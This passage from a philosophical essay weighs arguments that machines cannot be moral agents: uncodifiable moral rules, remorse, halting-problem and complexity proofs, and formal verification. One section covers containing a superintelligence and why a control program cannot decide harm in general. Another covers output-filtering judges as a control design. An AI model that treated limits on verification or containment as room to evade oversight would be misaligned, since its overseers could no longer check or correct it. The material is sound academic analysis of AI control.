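The word "code" can mean computer commands or moral rules. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022), an article on autonomous weapons and the laws of war, contrasts the two. A command gives an exact condition and action, such as replacing a 1 with a 0, while a moral rule, such as treating people with respect, covers countless situations and leaves most of the detail open.

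A neural network that decides benefit claims follows a code only in the sense that it carries out commands. Its software multiplies numbers that represent the application by numbers set during training, adds the results, and repeats this many times. No line of the software refers to hardship or good excuses. If the network is more lenient with a claimant who was in hospital than with one who forgot the deadline, that leniency comes from the combined effect of many numbers rather than from a rule someone wrote.

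The second premise is therefore true if "code" means a set of computer commands, and the first is plausible if it means a set of moral rules, but the argument needs one meaning that makes both true. Its defenders could say that the whole network amounts to one enormous rule for turning applications into decisions. But McDowell's examples concern rules that people could write down and apply mechanically, and they do not show that an enormous rule could not match a good judge. If a computer could in principle calculate everything a human brain does, such a rule would exist for people too, and the argument would show that people cannot make moral judgements either.

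### Graff on programmed and learning machines

Graff offers a separate argument against machines that learn. It concerns whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, including in situations that are new to it, rather than whether it could be a full moral agent. When people manage this, they rely on what Graff calls moral sensitivity, the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and in what way. Like playing jazz, it is a skill nobody can learn from a manual. It also resembles perception, because a good person often sees what matters as directly as one recognises a face.

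Programmed machines lack this skill because their rules have the form

F₁, …, Fₙ → A,

where each F is a type of morally relevant feature and A is an action. The care robot's rule might be to alert the family if the patient refuses a medicine and going without it raises the risk of a deadly disease. A finite list has to use types of feature that can recur, but Graff, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, argues that some of what matters in a relationship is unique to it, such as the history two friends share. Adding the condition that the family must be "appropriately concerned" does not help, because the robot would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern in a tone of voice or in how often people visit. GenEth, which learns its rules from cases, has the same problem because it works with a fixed set of duties.

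People overlook things too, but Graff thinks people are easier to correct than programs. A friend can point out what someone failed to notice, and that person may become more perceptive in general. Adding a rule to a program fixes only the kind of case the rule describes.

Neural networks avoid the fixed list because they learn features from examples. In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained one on the moral intuitions of 60 students, and it handled new cases with some accuracy. Graff objects that any set of examples, like the pupil's numbers up to 1000, fits many different patterns. Wittgenstein thought that people nevertheless continue in the same way because they share a "form of life", a background of natural reactions and common practices. Children look where a finger points and cry when they are hurt before anyone teaches them to. They then learn from their upbringing what counts as a rebuke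 or an apology. A parent who asks "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" relies on these reactions and practices. As Graff describes training, a network receives only a label or a score for each example.

Suppose the robot's patient must avoid gluten but tends to forget. The robot learns from examples to step in when he orders bread. If it has learned to react to the shape of a loaf rather than the harm gluten does, it will also stop him from buying gluten-free bread when a shop starts to sell it. Image classifiers have made stranger mistakes. In 2013, researchers found that changes too small to matter to a human viewer could make a network put an image it had correctly recognised into a completely different class.

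More training data might reduce such errors, but Graff doubts that it would be enough. A moral situation can involve sights, sounds and years of shared memories, which are hard to put into a training example, and new situations keep arising in society that no past example covers. Combining rules with learning does not help either, because the system still has the weakness of whichever part makes the final decision.

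Graff's conclusion is more modest than that of Purves and colleagues, and mainly concerns verification rather than what machines can do. Graff accepts that a learning machine might do the right thing at least as often as a good person, but argues that nobody could reliably know this in advance.

Graff also allows for machines in restricted areas, provided that designers can list nearly all the features that might matter and state without exceptions how they matter. These areas are more likely to fall under public morality, which covers decisions made on behalf of an organisation such as a government body. Officials usually do not know the people affected, and treating those people as individuals may even be unfair. Graff's example is triage after a disaster, when there is not enough treatment for everyone. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for triage, partly so that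 the outcome does not depend on which doctor is on duty. Only programmed or hybrid machines would qualify, since a purely learning machine could still generalise badly.

Being public is not enough, however. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money. Most had made simple administrative mistakes. Several members of parliament and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left too little freedom to look at individual cases. Telling an honest mistake from fraud takes the kind of discretion that Graff would not entrust to a rule-based machine. Graff treats this only as a guideline. Driving also takes discretion, but Graff thinks self-driving cars might be justified if they saved enough lives.

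### Whether human-like generalisation needs a human-like life

Parts of this account fit language models poorly. Graff says trainers cannot ask a network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to do so and get a relevant answer. A chatbot can also easily explain why a person who avoids gluten may eat gluten-free bread. Developers train models on explanations and written principles as well as labels. The text models learn from is full of people rebuking, excusing and forgiving one another, so it records much of a human form of life.

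A defender of Graff can answer that learning from a record of human life does not replace living one. People learn the point of a moral example partly because they can suffer and feel ashamed. A model trained only on descriptions of these experiences may match people's judgements in familiar cases and then depart from them in a new one, as the pupil did after 1000.

Wittgenstein's argument was originally about words and numbers, which weakens this rejoinder. If only those who share a human life could extend a pattern as people do, language models should not be able to use words sensibly in new contexts, yet they do so all the time. Graff grants their success with language but replies that moral situations are richer and harder to predict. That may well be true, but the reply now rests on the difficulty of the task rather than on the machine's lack of a human life.

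Researchers already test whether language models pick out morally relevant features, and such tests could help settle the matter. To test the rejoinder, they would need cases unlike anything in the training data, such as claims under an invented benefit scheme with unfamiliar purposes. They could vary relevant and irrelevant details and compare the model's verdicts with those of people who had not discussed the cases.

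The rejoinder would gain support if the model disagreed with people far more than they disagreed with one another, and if further training on text did not close the gap. Errors clustered around things people know from having a body, such as exhaustion or embarrassment, would strengthen the evidence. The rejoinder would lose support if the model's disagreements fell within the human range, and if explaining one mistake also corrected related cases that the explanation had not mentioned.

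No number of tests could rule out a later surprise from a machine, but the same is true of people. We have some extra reason to expect other people to behave in familiar ways, because their bodies and upbringing are similar to ours. That difference justifies testing a machine more thoroughly than a person, but not dismissing every possible test result.

If a human-like life did turn out to matter, researchers would next need to find out which parts of it matter. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency*, a conference abstract that builds on Graff, considers hormones, metabolism and the sensing of the body's internal state, and asks whether computers could emulate them. If computers could, the limit would apply only to machines without such processes.

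### Sparrow on remorse and moral authority

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a technical problem does not. This argument would still apply if a machine generalised exactly as people do.

In Sparrow's main example, Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live for another decade in reduced health. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, although they wouldn't object to using an app to calculate mortgage interest. The difference is that Adam can't hand this decision to someone else as he could the calculation, and any remorse about it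 will be his.

Sparrow concludes that machines lack moral authority, because the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life and seriousness of the person who gives it. Sparrow also concludes that machines cannot face dilemmas of their own, because it makes no sense to think of a machine as feeling remorse. Both problems arise whether the machine follows written rules or learned its behaviour.

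Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the example. An AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed, cannot decide and is running out of time, so he accepts Hal's advice, knowing that he remains responsible. This seems much less objectionable. Gogoshin also suggests that remorse may be part of how human morality works without being necessary for every moral agent, since a machine might recognise what matters morally and be moved by it in some other way.

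Both versions of the story are mainly about Adam. He would still be responsible if he had followed a priest's advice, and that would not rule out the priest being a moral agent. Sparrow's case against machines as agents therefore rests on remorse. This brings him close to Himma and Véliz, but he puts more emphasis on expression. In his view, people could credit a machine with remorse only if it had a sufficiently expressive face and body and a place in their daily lives. He adds that it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine, which would make the claim that machines cannot be moral partly a matter of definition.

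## Proofs from the halting problem

The arguments about feeling, reasons and rules depend on philosophical premises that someone can reject. A few authors have tried to avoid this by arguing from computer science, where there are problems that provably no program can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, like one that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 until the total becomes negative. The halting problem is to tell, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program will ever stop. An algorithm is a procedure that a computer could carry out step by step. It solves a yes-or-no problem only if it finishes with the right answer for every input. A problem that no algorithm solves is undecidable.

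Simply running the program is not enough. If it stops, that settles the matter, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop a second later or never. Turing proved that no cleverer method always works either. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose there is a checker H that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program stops on that input.
2. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as an input. Write a new program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite. If H reports that P stops, D goes into an endless loop, and if H reports that P runs forever, D stops.
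3. Now give D its own text. If H reports that D stops, D runs forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way.
4. So H cannot exist.

The theorem applies to every known kind of digital computer. For each would-be checker, there is some program on which it gives a wrong answer or no answer, but this does not mean that some program makes every checker fail. Many programs are easy to check. One without any loops, for example, is bound to stop. And a single program with a single input either stops or doesn't, so a "checker" that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" must get that case right, even if nobody knows which.

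### A robot that has to judge railway software

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, construct a case in which a robot has all the facts and one of its two options is clearly right, yet the robot cannot work out which. They reach this case through four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley and a railway switch.

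In the first version, the trolley is heading for a group of children, and the agent could divert it onto a track where men are working. No choice is right, although one may be the lesser evil. In the second version, the trolley is heading safely for an abandoned track, but a notorious villainess stands at the switch, ready to send it towards the workers. The agent can stop her only by shooting her, and does not know that she is about to change her mind. In the third version, she is already pulling the lever, but the agent does not know that rust has jammed it. Shooting her would be wrong in both the second and third versions, but neither a human nor a robot could know that.

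The fourth version removes these obstacles. The same villainess, who says she has reformed, wrote the software for an automatic switch that the railway is about to install. She delivers the unit in person and hands over the complete source code. A guard must hold her while checking whether any sequence of input signals could make the software send a train onto a track closed for repairs. If so, she must stay in custody; otherwise, the guard must release her and let her install the switch. The answer depends only on the code, not on chance or free will. Englert and colleagues then replace the guard with a robot.

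Real software contains hidden behaviour of this kind. Programmers have long added "Easter eggs" that appear only after a particular sequence of inputs, and the Michelangelo virus became apparent only on a certain date. The robot therefore has to work out whether any input would make the program reach one particular instruction.

To make this easier, the engineer also promises that her program runs in linear time. That is, for some fixed number c, the program always finishes within c × n + c steps on an input n symbols long. This promise excludes infinite loops, but Proposition 10 of the paper shows that the halting problem still matters. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every linear-time program and every instruction in it, whether some input makes the program reach that instruction.

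The proof is a reduction, which means that it converts every instance of the halting problem into an instance of the new problem:

1. Take any program B and any input y for it.
2. Write a program A that, on receiving an input n symbols long, ignores what the symbols are and simulates the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B stops within those n steps, A goes to instruction i, which sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise A finishes harmlessly.
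4. With a carefully built simulator, A always finishes in linear time.
5. If B stops on y after N steps, every input of at least N symbols makes A reach i. If B never stops, no input does.
6. So an algorithm that could always tell whether A ever reaches i could also tell whether B stops on y, which no algorithm can always do.

Suppose B stops after exactly a million steps. The switch would work correctly on every sequence of fewer than a million signals and send a train at the workers on every sequence of a million or more. Tests with sequences of up to 900,000 signals would not reveal the fault.

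The mathematics is sound, but Englert and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a single situation in which a computer cannot recognise the right choice. The proposition only rules out a robot that gives the right verdict on all software, and for any particular piece of software, some robot does give the right verdict. Still, an engineer who knew exactly how a robot checks programs could write one on which it fails, just as D is constructed to make H fail. The limit therefore matters most when someone is trying to exploit it.

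The robot could also make sure that it never clears a saboteur. It could test every possible sequence of signals in order of length, since each test is sure to finish. If the software is malicious, the robot will eventually find a sequence that proves it, but if the software is safe, the search will never end. The robot's only failure would be to detain an innocent engineer forever. Even that failure arises only because the story ties the engineer's release to the software's approval. A real railway could let the engineer go and still refuse to install software that nobody had shown to be safe.

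In the paper's military version, drones inspect the autopilots of convoys of self-driving vehicles and must use deadly force if, and only if, someone has turned the software into a weapon. Doing nothing is no longer the safe option, because a mistake in either direction can kill people. Englert and colleagues admit that the hard cases might be rare and artificial, since the theorem concerns the worst case. They add that it is difficult even to define a typical program when there are infinitely many.

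They also fear that a government could use the theorem to excuse war crimes by its robots as provably unavoidable malfunctions. This would be a bad excuse because, although the theorem may explain why a robot reached no verdict about a convoy, a person decided what the robot should do without one.

### A drone that might never decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws from the halting problem the much stronger conclusion that machines which learn their moral principles from examples cannot be moral agents.

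Passamonti first puts moral problems into a standard form, the "constrained algorithmic moral question". The question is whether an action x has a moral property P, such as being permissible, and is consistent with all the agent's prior moral commitments C₁, C₂ and so on. The consistency requirement comes from the psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene, who define moral reasoning as consciously checking a moral judgement for consistency with one's other commitments.

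The example is a military drone that has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It finds enemy aircraft at a base, concludes that a strike would be consistent with all three, and sets its course. Then a crowd of civilians gathers near the target, apparently as human shields, and the drone has to work out again whether the strike is consistent with its commitments. If the new calculation never finishes, the drone will carry on with the strike and kill the civilians without having decided to.

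To rule this out, Passamonti imagines a separate "Moral Checking Machine" whose only task is to establish in advance whether the drone's calculation will finish. The argument is then:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, within the time available.
2. Because of the halting problem, no Moral Checking Machine can tell with certainty whether an artificial agent will do so.
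3. So nobody can guarantee that a machine with learned principles will always reach a decision.
4. So no such machine is a moral agent.

Passamonti applies this to every bottom-up technology, including those nobody has invented yet, but leaves open how far it applies to machines with written rules. Passamonti distinguishes the two because people cannot read what a bottom-up machine has learned, and so cannot predict how it will behave in a new situation.

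The third step does not follow from the second. Turing ruled out a single checker for all programs, but the drone is one program, and a checker built only for it might be completely reliable. The fourth step also does not follow from the third. Even if nobody could guarantee that the drone always reaches a decision, it might still always reach one, because the missing guarantee is a limit on what people know about the drone.

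This argument also applies poorly to machines with learned principles. An ordinary neural network carries out a fixed number of operations on each input, whatever its training, so an engineer can guarantee that the calculation will end without knowing what the network has learned.

A program that reasons from written principles is more likely to get stuck. It might state its commitments in first-order logic, the standard formal language for claims about "all" and "some". The logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every set of statements in that language, whether they contradict one another.

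Passamonti also calls moral reasoning "computationally intractable" because of the halting problem, which confuses intractability with undecidability. No algorithm can solve an undecidable problem, however long it runs, while an intractable problem has an algorithm that takes too long to be useful. The drone's difficulty is time. If it will reach the target in ten seconds, a calculation that takes an hour is no more useful than one that never ends.

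### Machines that halt by design

Engineers can prevent endless calculations simply by stopping them after a fixed time and doing something chosen in advance. Passamonti's drone kills the civilians only because it carries on with the strike by default. If it had to abort unless it reconfirmed the target shortly before firing, an endless calculation would cause it to abort the mission.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can tell, for an arbitrary AI system, whether its outputs will always be acceptable. They propose a general approach in which designers instead build a system from parts known to halt, and combine those parts only in ways that preserve this property.

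A system built on a language model can easily lose the guarantee that it will halt. A chatbot keeps adding tokens until it produces a marker that ends the text. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so operators cap the length of the output. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly, feeding the results of each step into the next, and this outer loop may have no cap. Some developers make reasoning models think longer by suppressing the marker that would end their reasoning and inserting the word "Wait". A limit on the total number of steps restores the guarantee.

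Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal with a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it is weaker than a step limit because it works only if the system pursues its goal well enough to stop.

Their most useful proposal is a filter. Suppose a second program, the judge, can determine whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The system passes each of the model's outputs to the judge and releases it only if the judge accepts it. Otherwise, the system releases a standard output that the judge is known to accept. As long as the model and the judge both halt, the system never releases anything that the judge rejects. In a benefits program, for example, the judge might reject any refusal that cites no ground in the statute, and the claimant would instead receive a notice that a caseworker will look at the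 claim.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. If McDowell was right that written rules cannot cover every moral case, a judge that applies such rules will get some cases wrong. A judge that is another trained network may have its own faults.

A default can also be wrong. Aborting the strike might leave the aircraft free to bomb a town the next morning. If the benefits program runs out of time and refuses the claim, someone eligible may go without money. If it pays, the ministry may later demand back money that an ineligible claimant has already spent. People have to choose between such defaults in advance, on moral grounds. Melo and colleagues say that a machine that always halts can still be misaligned.

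However, Melo and colleagues go too far in claiming that a computer can in principle check the other properties of any system that always halts. The linear-time programs in Proposition 10 always halt, yet no algorithm can tell for every such program whether it would ever reach a dangerous instruction. The claim becomes true if the length of the input is also limited, because a checker could then in principle try every possible input. They assume such a limit in their example, a network with an input of exactly L bits and therefore 2ᴸ possible inputs. With only 300 bits, there are already more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

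### Whether a human reviewer could do better

Englert and colleagues expressly make no claim about what a human guard could do. Passamonti is less cautious and says that a human operator would always decide, even if the decision was to carry on. This overestimates people, who sometimes freeze or run out of time. If carrying on because time has run out counts as a decision for an operator, it is unclear why it would not count as one for a drone. If it does not count, people fail the test too.

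The guard also probably could not check the engineer's code more reliably than the robot could. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) quotes Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who is "subject to strict discipline" is in effect a universal machine, one that can carry out any program. A guard who follows a fixed checking procedure therefore has the same limits as the robot and works more slowly.

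The theorem applies to the guard unless the guard has a kind of insight that no program could reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians have such insight, but most logicians who have examined his argument reject it. Even people with such insight might not be able to settle every case.

It can be very hard to tell whether even a tiny program will ever stop. A busy beaver is a program for a simple abstract computer that starts with a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. To identify it, mathematicians must work out which of its rivals never stop. The leading candidate among programs with five internal states, which two researchers found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had yet proved that about 40 other five-state programs would run forever. The Busy Beaver Challenge,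 an online collaboration, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. For six states, the record holder in 2016 ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

People can therefore settle cases that no existing program can, but here they did so by inventing methods that a computer could then carry out. A human guard could also question the engineer or ask a colleague. But in Englert and colleagues' scenario, the code already contains the answer, so their replies could at most help the guard guess it.

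### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) apply the halting problem to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the brightest people. Under their definition of containment, a control program must stop the machine from acting whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise. The control program would therefore have to solve the "harming problem" of determining whether a given program with a given input will harm people.

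A short proof shows that the harming problem is undecidable. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I. So anyone who could always solve the harming problem could also solve the halting problem.

They then add the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can contain it. Similarly, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines the halting problem with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably.

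This definition of containment is very demanding, because the control program has to permit every harmless action as well as block every harmful one. No theorem rules out a control program that blocks everything it cannot show to be harmless. Such a program would waste some of the machine's useful abilities, perhaps most of them, depending on the machine and on how good the control program is. Also, a machine that can run any program need not do so. An ordinary office computer has this ability, and its owner may still know exactly what the payroll software does.

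Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use smartphones every day without proof that they are safe, and are confident for all practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. The researchers doubt that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it comes from the machine's abilities and how little people would understand it, not from the theorem, which applies equally to smartphones.

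They also use Rice's theorem, a more general result. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the property holds. Always producing morally acceptable outputs is such a property, provided someone can define it precisely. So no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether its outputs are always morally acceptable.

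Rice's theorem does not cover moral competence, because moral competence depends on how a program reaches its decisions as well as on what it decides. Two benefits programs might give the same decision on every claim, one by weighing the claimant's hardship and the other by looking up each answer in an enormous table. They compute the same thing but differ in moral competence. The theorem does not cover consciousness either, if two programs that compute the same thing could differ in whether they are conscious.

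### Proofs about particular programs

The theorems rule out a single checker that works for all programs, but people can still prove properties of individual programs. This is called formal verification, and Englert and colleagues want to require it before anyone may sell an intelligent machine. The producer would have to submit the software, a specification of what it should do, and a computer-checkable proof that it meets the specification.

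The halting problem does not make this rule unworkable, because the producer has to find the proof and the authority only has to check it. Checking means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones, which always finishes. A producer who cannot find a proof can simplify the design until they can. Under this rule, the suspect engineer would have to prove that her switch was safe, so the robot would no longer have to work that out from the code.

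Englert and colleagues also want every such machine to keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can establish how an accident happened. The machine would sign each entry with a secret cryptographic key built into its hardware, which would let anyone read the log but not forge an entry. They don't intend these proposals to justify autonomous weapons, which they think nobody should develop.

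Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification useless for containing a superintelligence, because it worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. It now works for a much wider range of programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

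The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude wrote proofs that the tested programs would never crash, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests and every input under 64 megabytes, and that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs the tests had missed.

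An input of 64 megabytes has about half a billion bits, so nobody could try every possible input of that size, but a proof covers them all. The project avoided the obstacle in Proposition 10 by limiting the length of the input and by dealing with particular programs, some of which Claude repaired first. Even so, Claude could not find proofs for some of its targets.

The guarantees also hold only for a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and, as EconoTimes points out, they do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs. The requirement that a program not crash is also unusually easy to state precisely.

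Even in simple programming exercises, the specification may not capture what people want. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 has a valid proof of correctness, even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

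Vempaty and colleagues also tested how often verified programs have this kind of gap. Following another team's method, they had a language model write solutions to a standard set of exercises, and a proof checker accepted 99.1 per cent of them. But about 95 per cent of the accepted solutions stated no condition that the program's result had to meet, so the checker had mostly confirmed basic properties, such as that the programs would finish. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting only the acceptance rate, since the other team's method never asked for such conditions. Their own method always requires a link to a separately written specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests on two further sets of exercises.

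For moral decisions, writing the specification is the hard part. A ministry could usefully ask for a proof that its benefits program never stops a payment without two weeks' notice, or that changing only the claimant's name never changes the decision. But a proof that the program never treats anyone unfairly would first require an exact definition of unfair treatment, which defenders of uncodifiability think nobody can give.

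### How strong a claim the proofs support

The halting problem does not support the claim that no machine can be a moral agent. That conclusion would also require that a moral agent be able to judge every possible program correctly, and there is no reason to think that any person can. The halting problem also does not support the more modest claim about foreseeable technology, because the theorem applies to all computers, however well or badly they behave, and better technology will not change it.

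It does show that no machine could be a perfect moral judge, if a perfect judge must answer every question of the kind the robot faced about the engineer's software. Most moral decisions don't require answering such questions. A caseworker deciding a benefit claim has a limited file to read and never needs to know what an arbitrary program would do with an input of any length. An AI system that vets software from strangers faces questions closer to the robot's, and its designers should expect it to be wrong or give no answer about some programs.

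No single procedure can determine, for every possible machine, whether its outputs will always be acceptable. The claim that nobody could verify a machine's moral agency is true only in this weak sense. Designers can often prove something useful about a particular machine, especially if they planned for the proof from the start, but only about requirements they can state exactly.

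## Computational cost and conflicting requirements

Even if a ministry could state exactly what it wanted from a machine, the machine might fail to deliver it, either because finding the best decision would take too long or because the requirements contradict one another. There are theorems about both problems, and they apply to far more ordinary decisions than whether an unknown program will ever stop.

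### Problems that outgrow any computer

Suppose a town council expects a flood and is considering measures such as evacuating a care home, closing the riverside road or opening the school as a shelter. It cannot judge them one at a time because they affect one another. Evacuating the care home does a lot of good, but not if the riverside road is the only way out and the council has closed it.

If a council can either take or reject each of n measures, there are 2ⁿ possible plans. A computer that evaluates a billion plans a second needs 13 days to go through every plan for 50 measures, about 37 years for 60, and about 39 billion years for 90. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more measures in the same time.

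Complexity theory is the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. A problem is usually considered tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³ for an input of size n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

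NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which polynomial time is enough to check a proposed solution. Suppose the council asks whether any plan would get at least 900 of the town's 1,000 residents to safety. Finding such a plan might take years, but the council may be able to check a proposed plan in minutes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, or equivalently that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved this.

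### What moral theories ask a machine to work out

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies this theory to the three main families of moral theory, starting with consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. To separate the difficulty of choosing from that of predicting, Stenseke assumes the machine can consult an imaginary oracle that instantly reveals how good any plan's outcome would be. Choosing the best of n single acts then takes only n queries, and choosing the best plan of one or two acts takes about n². If a plan can contain any number of acts, the machine again needs roughly 2ⁿ queries. It needs even more if the order of the acts matters, as it does when the council has to evacuate the care home before it closes the road. Ten measures make 1,023 plans if order doesn't matter and nearly ten million if it does.

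Real machines have no oracle and must predict outcomes themselves. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. For example, heavy rain makes the river more likely to overflow, and an overflowing river makes a blocked road more likely. In a simple chain like this, a computer can quickly calculate how likely the road is to be blocked. But in networks where many causes feed into many effects, calculating an exact probability is NP-hard, and so is finding an approximation that is guaranteed to be close.

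Prediction becomes even harder when the situation keeps changing and the machine can see only part of it. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may be getting into mischief. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is at least NP-hard, and even guaranteeing an approximate solution is intractable in general.

Deontology, which judges acts by rules or duties, seems to need much less computation. A machine that had stored the right act for every situation would only have to look it up. In a 2020 analysis that Stenseke cites, Lindner and colleagues found that checking a plan against deontological principles takes time proportional to its length, while the utilitarian check is intractable. Stenseke replies that this leaves out most of the work, because somebody first has to establish the right act for every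 situation, and the machine has to recognise which situation it is in.

One example is the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you. A machine that considers only its own preferences can apply the rule with little computation, but the results are bad, since a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the machine instead checks two possible acts against five preferences of each of eight billion people, it must make 80 billion checks. The council's computer could do that in 80 seconds, but finding out what all those people prefer would be much harder.

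Rules also take a lot of computation to apply when the right act depends on what others will do. To predict someone who is also trying to predict it, a machine has to model what that person expects it to do, what the person thinks the machine expects, and so on. With four possible models of the other person at each of four levels, the machine has to solve 256 planning problems, each already intractable in general.

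A moral community might look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. Finding the one with the greatest joint benefit is NP-hard. It is much easier to find an arrangement in which people follow a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights, though finding the best such arrangement is usually NP-hard too. Stenseke therefore suggests designing institutions that make good behaviour easy, so that nobody has to calculate what to do.

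Designers face a similar choice when a machine reasons about duties in formal logic. First-order logic is undecidable, as Church proved. Simpler logics can be decidable, but many of those that can express necessity, time or obligation are still intractable. One logic of obligation and permission that Stenseke discusses is tractable, but only because it can express very little.

Virtue ethics is harder to analyse because it concerns a person's whole character. Stenseke isolates one part of it, learning from experience, and applies the No Free Lunch theorem to it. For example, if a program has to predict on three days in a row whether the next day will be sunny or rainy, there are eight possible sequences of weather. Whatever method the program uses, it gets all three days right in exactly one sequence and all three wrong in another, and it is right half the time on average across all eight.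 A learner can do better than chance only if the world has patterns and the learner's assumptions fit them.

Stenseke concludes from this that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The argument assumes that P and NP are different, but part of it would hold even if they were equal. For instance, the general problem of planning for several cooperating agents with different information provably takes more than polynomial time.

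### Worst cases and good enough answers

An imperfect machine might still be very good, because NP-hardness describes how computing time grows in the worst case, and many real cases are small or have a helpful structure. A council with 12 possible measures has only 4,096 plans to consider. If it has 60, but the 30 in the north of the town don't affect the 30 in the south, it can plan each half separately. That reduces the number of plans from 2⁶⁰ to about two billion, which a computer checking a billion plans per second can evaluate in about two seconds instead of 37 years. Engineers who check chip designs routinely use programs that solve NP-hard problems with many thousands of variables, because the formulas that arise in practice are rarely the hardest ones.

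Stenseke acknowledges that small or well-structured cases can be manageable, but warns that a simplified model may leave out important connections. For example, a council might make separate flood plans for the north and south of its area. If a flood knocks out the power station in the north, the pumps in the south will stop, and both plans may fail.

The machine could also accept a solution that is less than optimal. Suppose a prison governor wants to divide prisoners between two wings to separate as many hostile pairs as possible. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time method is guaranteed to separate at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. A recent result shows that this guarantee is close to the best possible. The unique games conjecture was already known to imply that achieving a noticeably better guarantee for problems like the governor's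 is NP-hard, and *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, lists a proof of the conjecture among hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

Stenseke mostly sets approximations aside, partly because the theories require the best act, and partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close to the best is close enough. If the best act is worth 100 and the machine can guarantee only 50, is that acceptable? This is a fair question, but it is a moral one about how much to demand, and people regularly answer it when they decide how long to spend on a decision. Stenseke also notes that many consequentialists, including John Stuart Mill, offered their principle as a standard for judging acts, not a procedure for choosing them. A machine or person that does not always calculate the best act has therefore not necessarily rejected that standard.

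Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis applies the same limits to people. Brains also have limited time and memory, so human morality cannot consist of solving intractable problems, and a theory that required people to solve them would require the impossible. This would help explain why people rely on habits and rules of thumb. In one large analysis of experimental games, people thought on average only about one and a half steps ahead about what others would do.

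The limits can even help people behave well. Two purely self-interested players who know they will meet exactly a hundred times have no reason to cooperate in the last round, since neither can retaliate afterwards. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. But in one mathematical model, players with too little memory to count to a hundred can cooperate stably.

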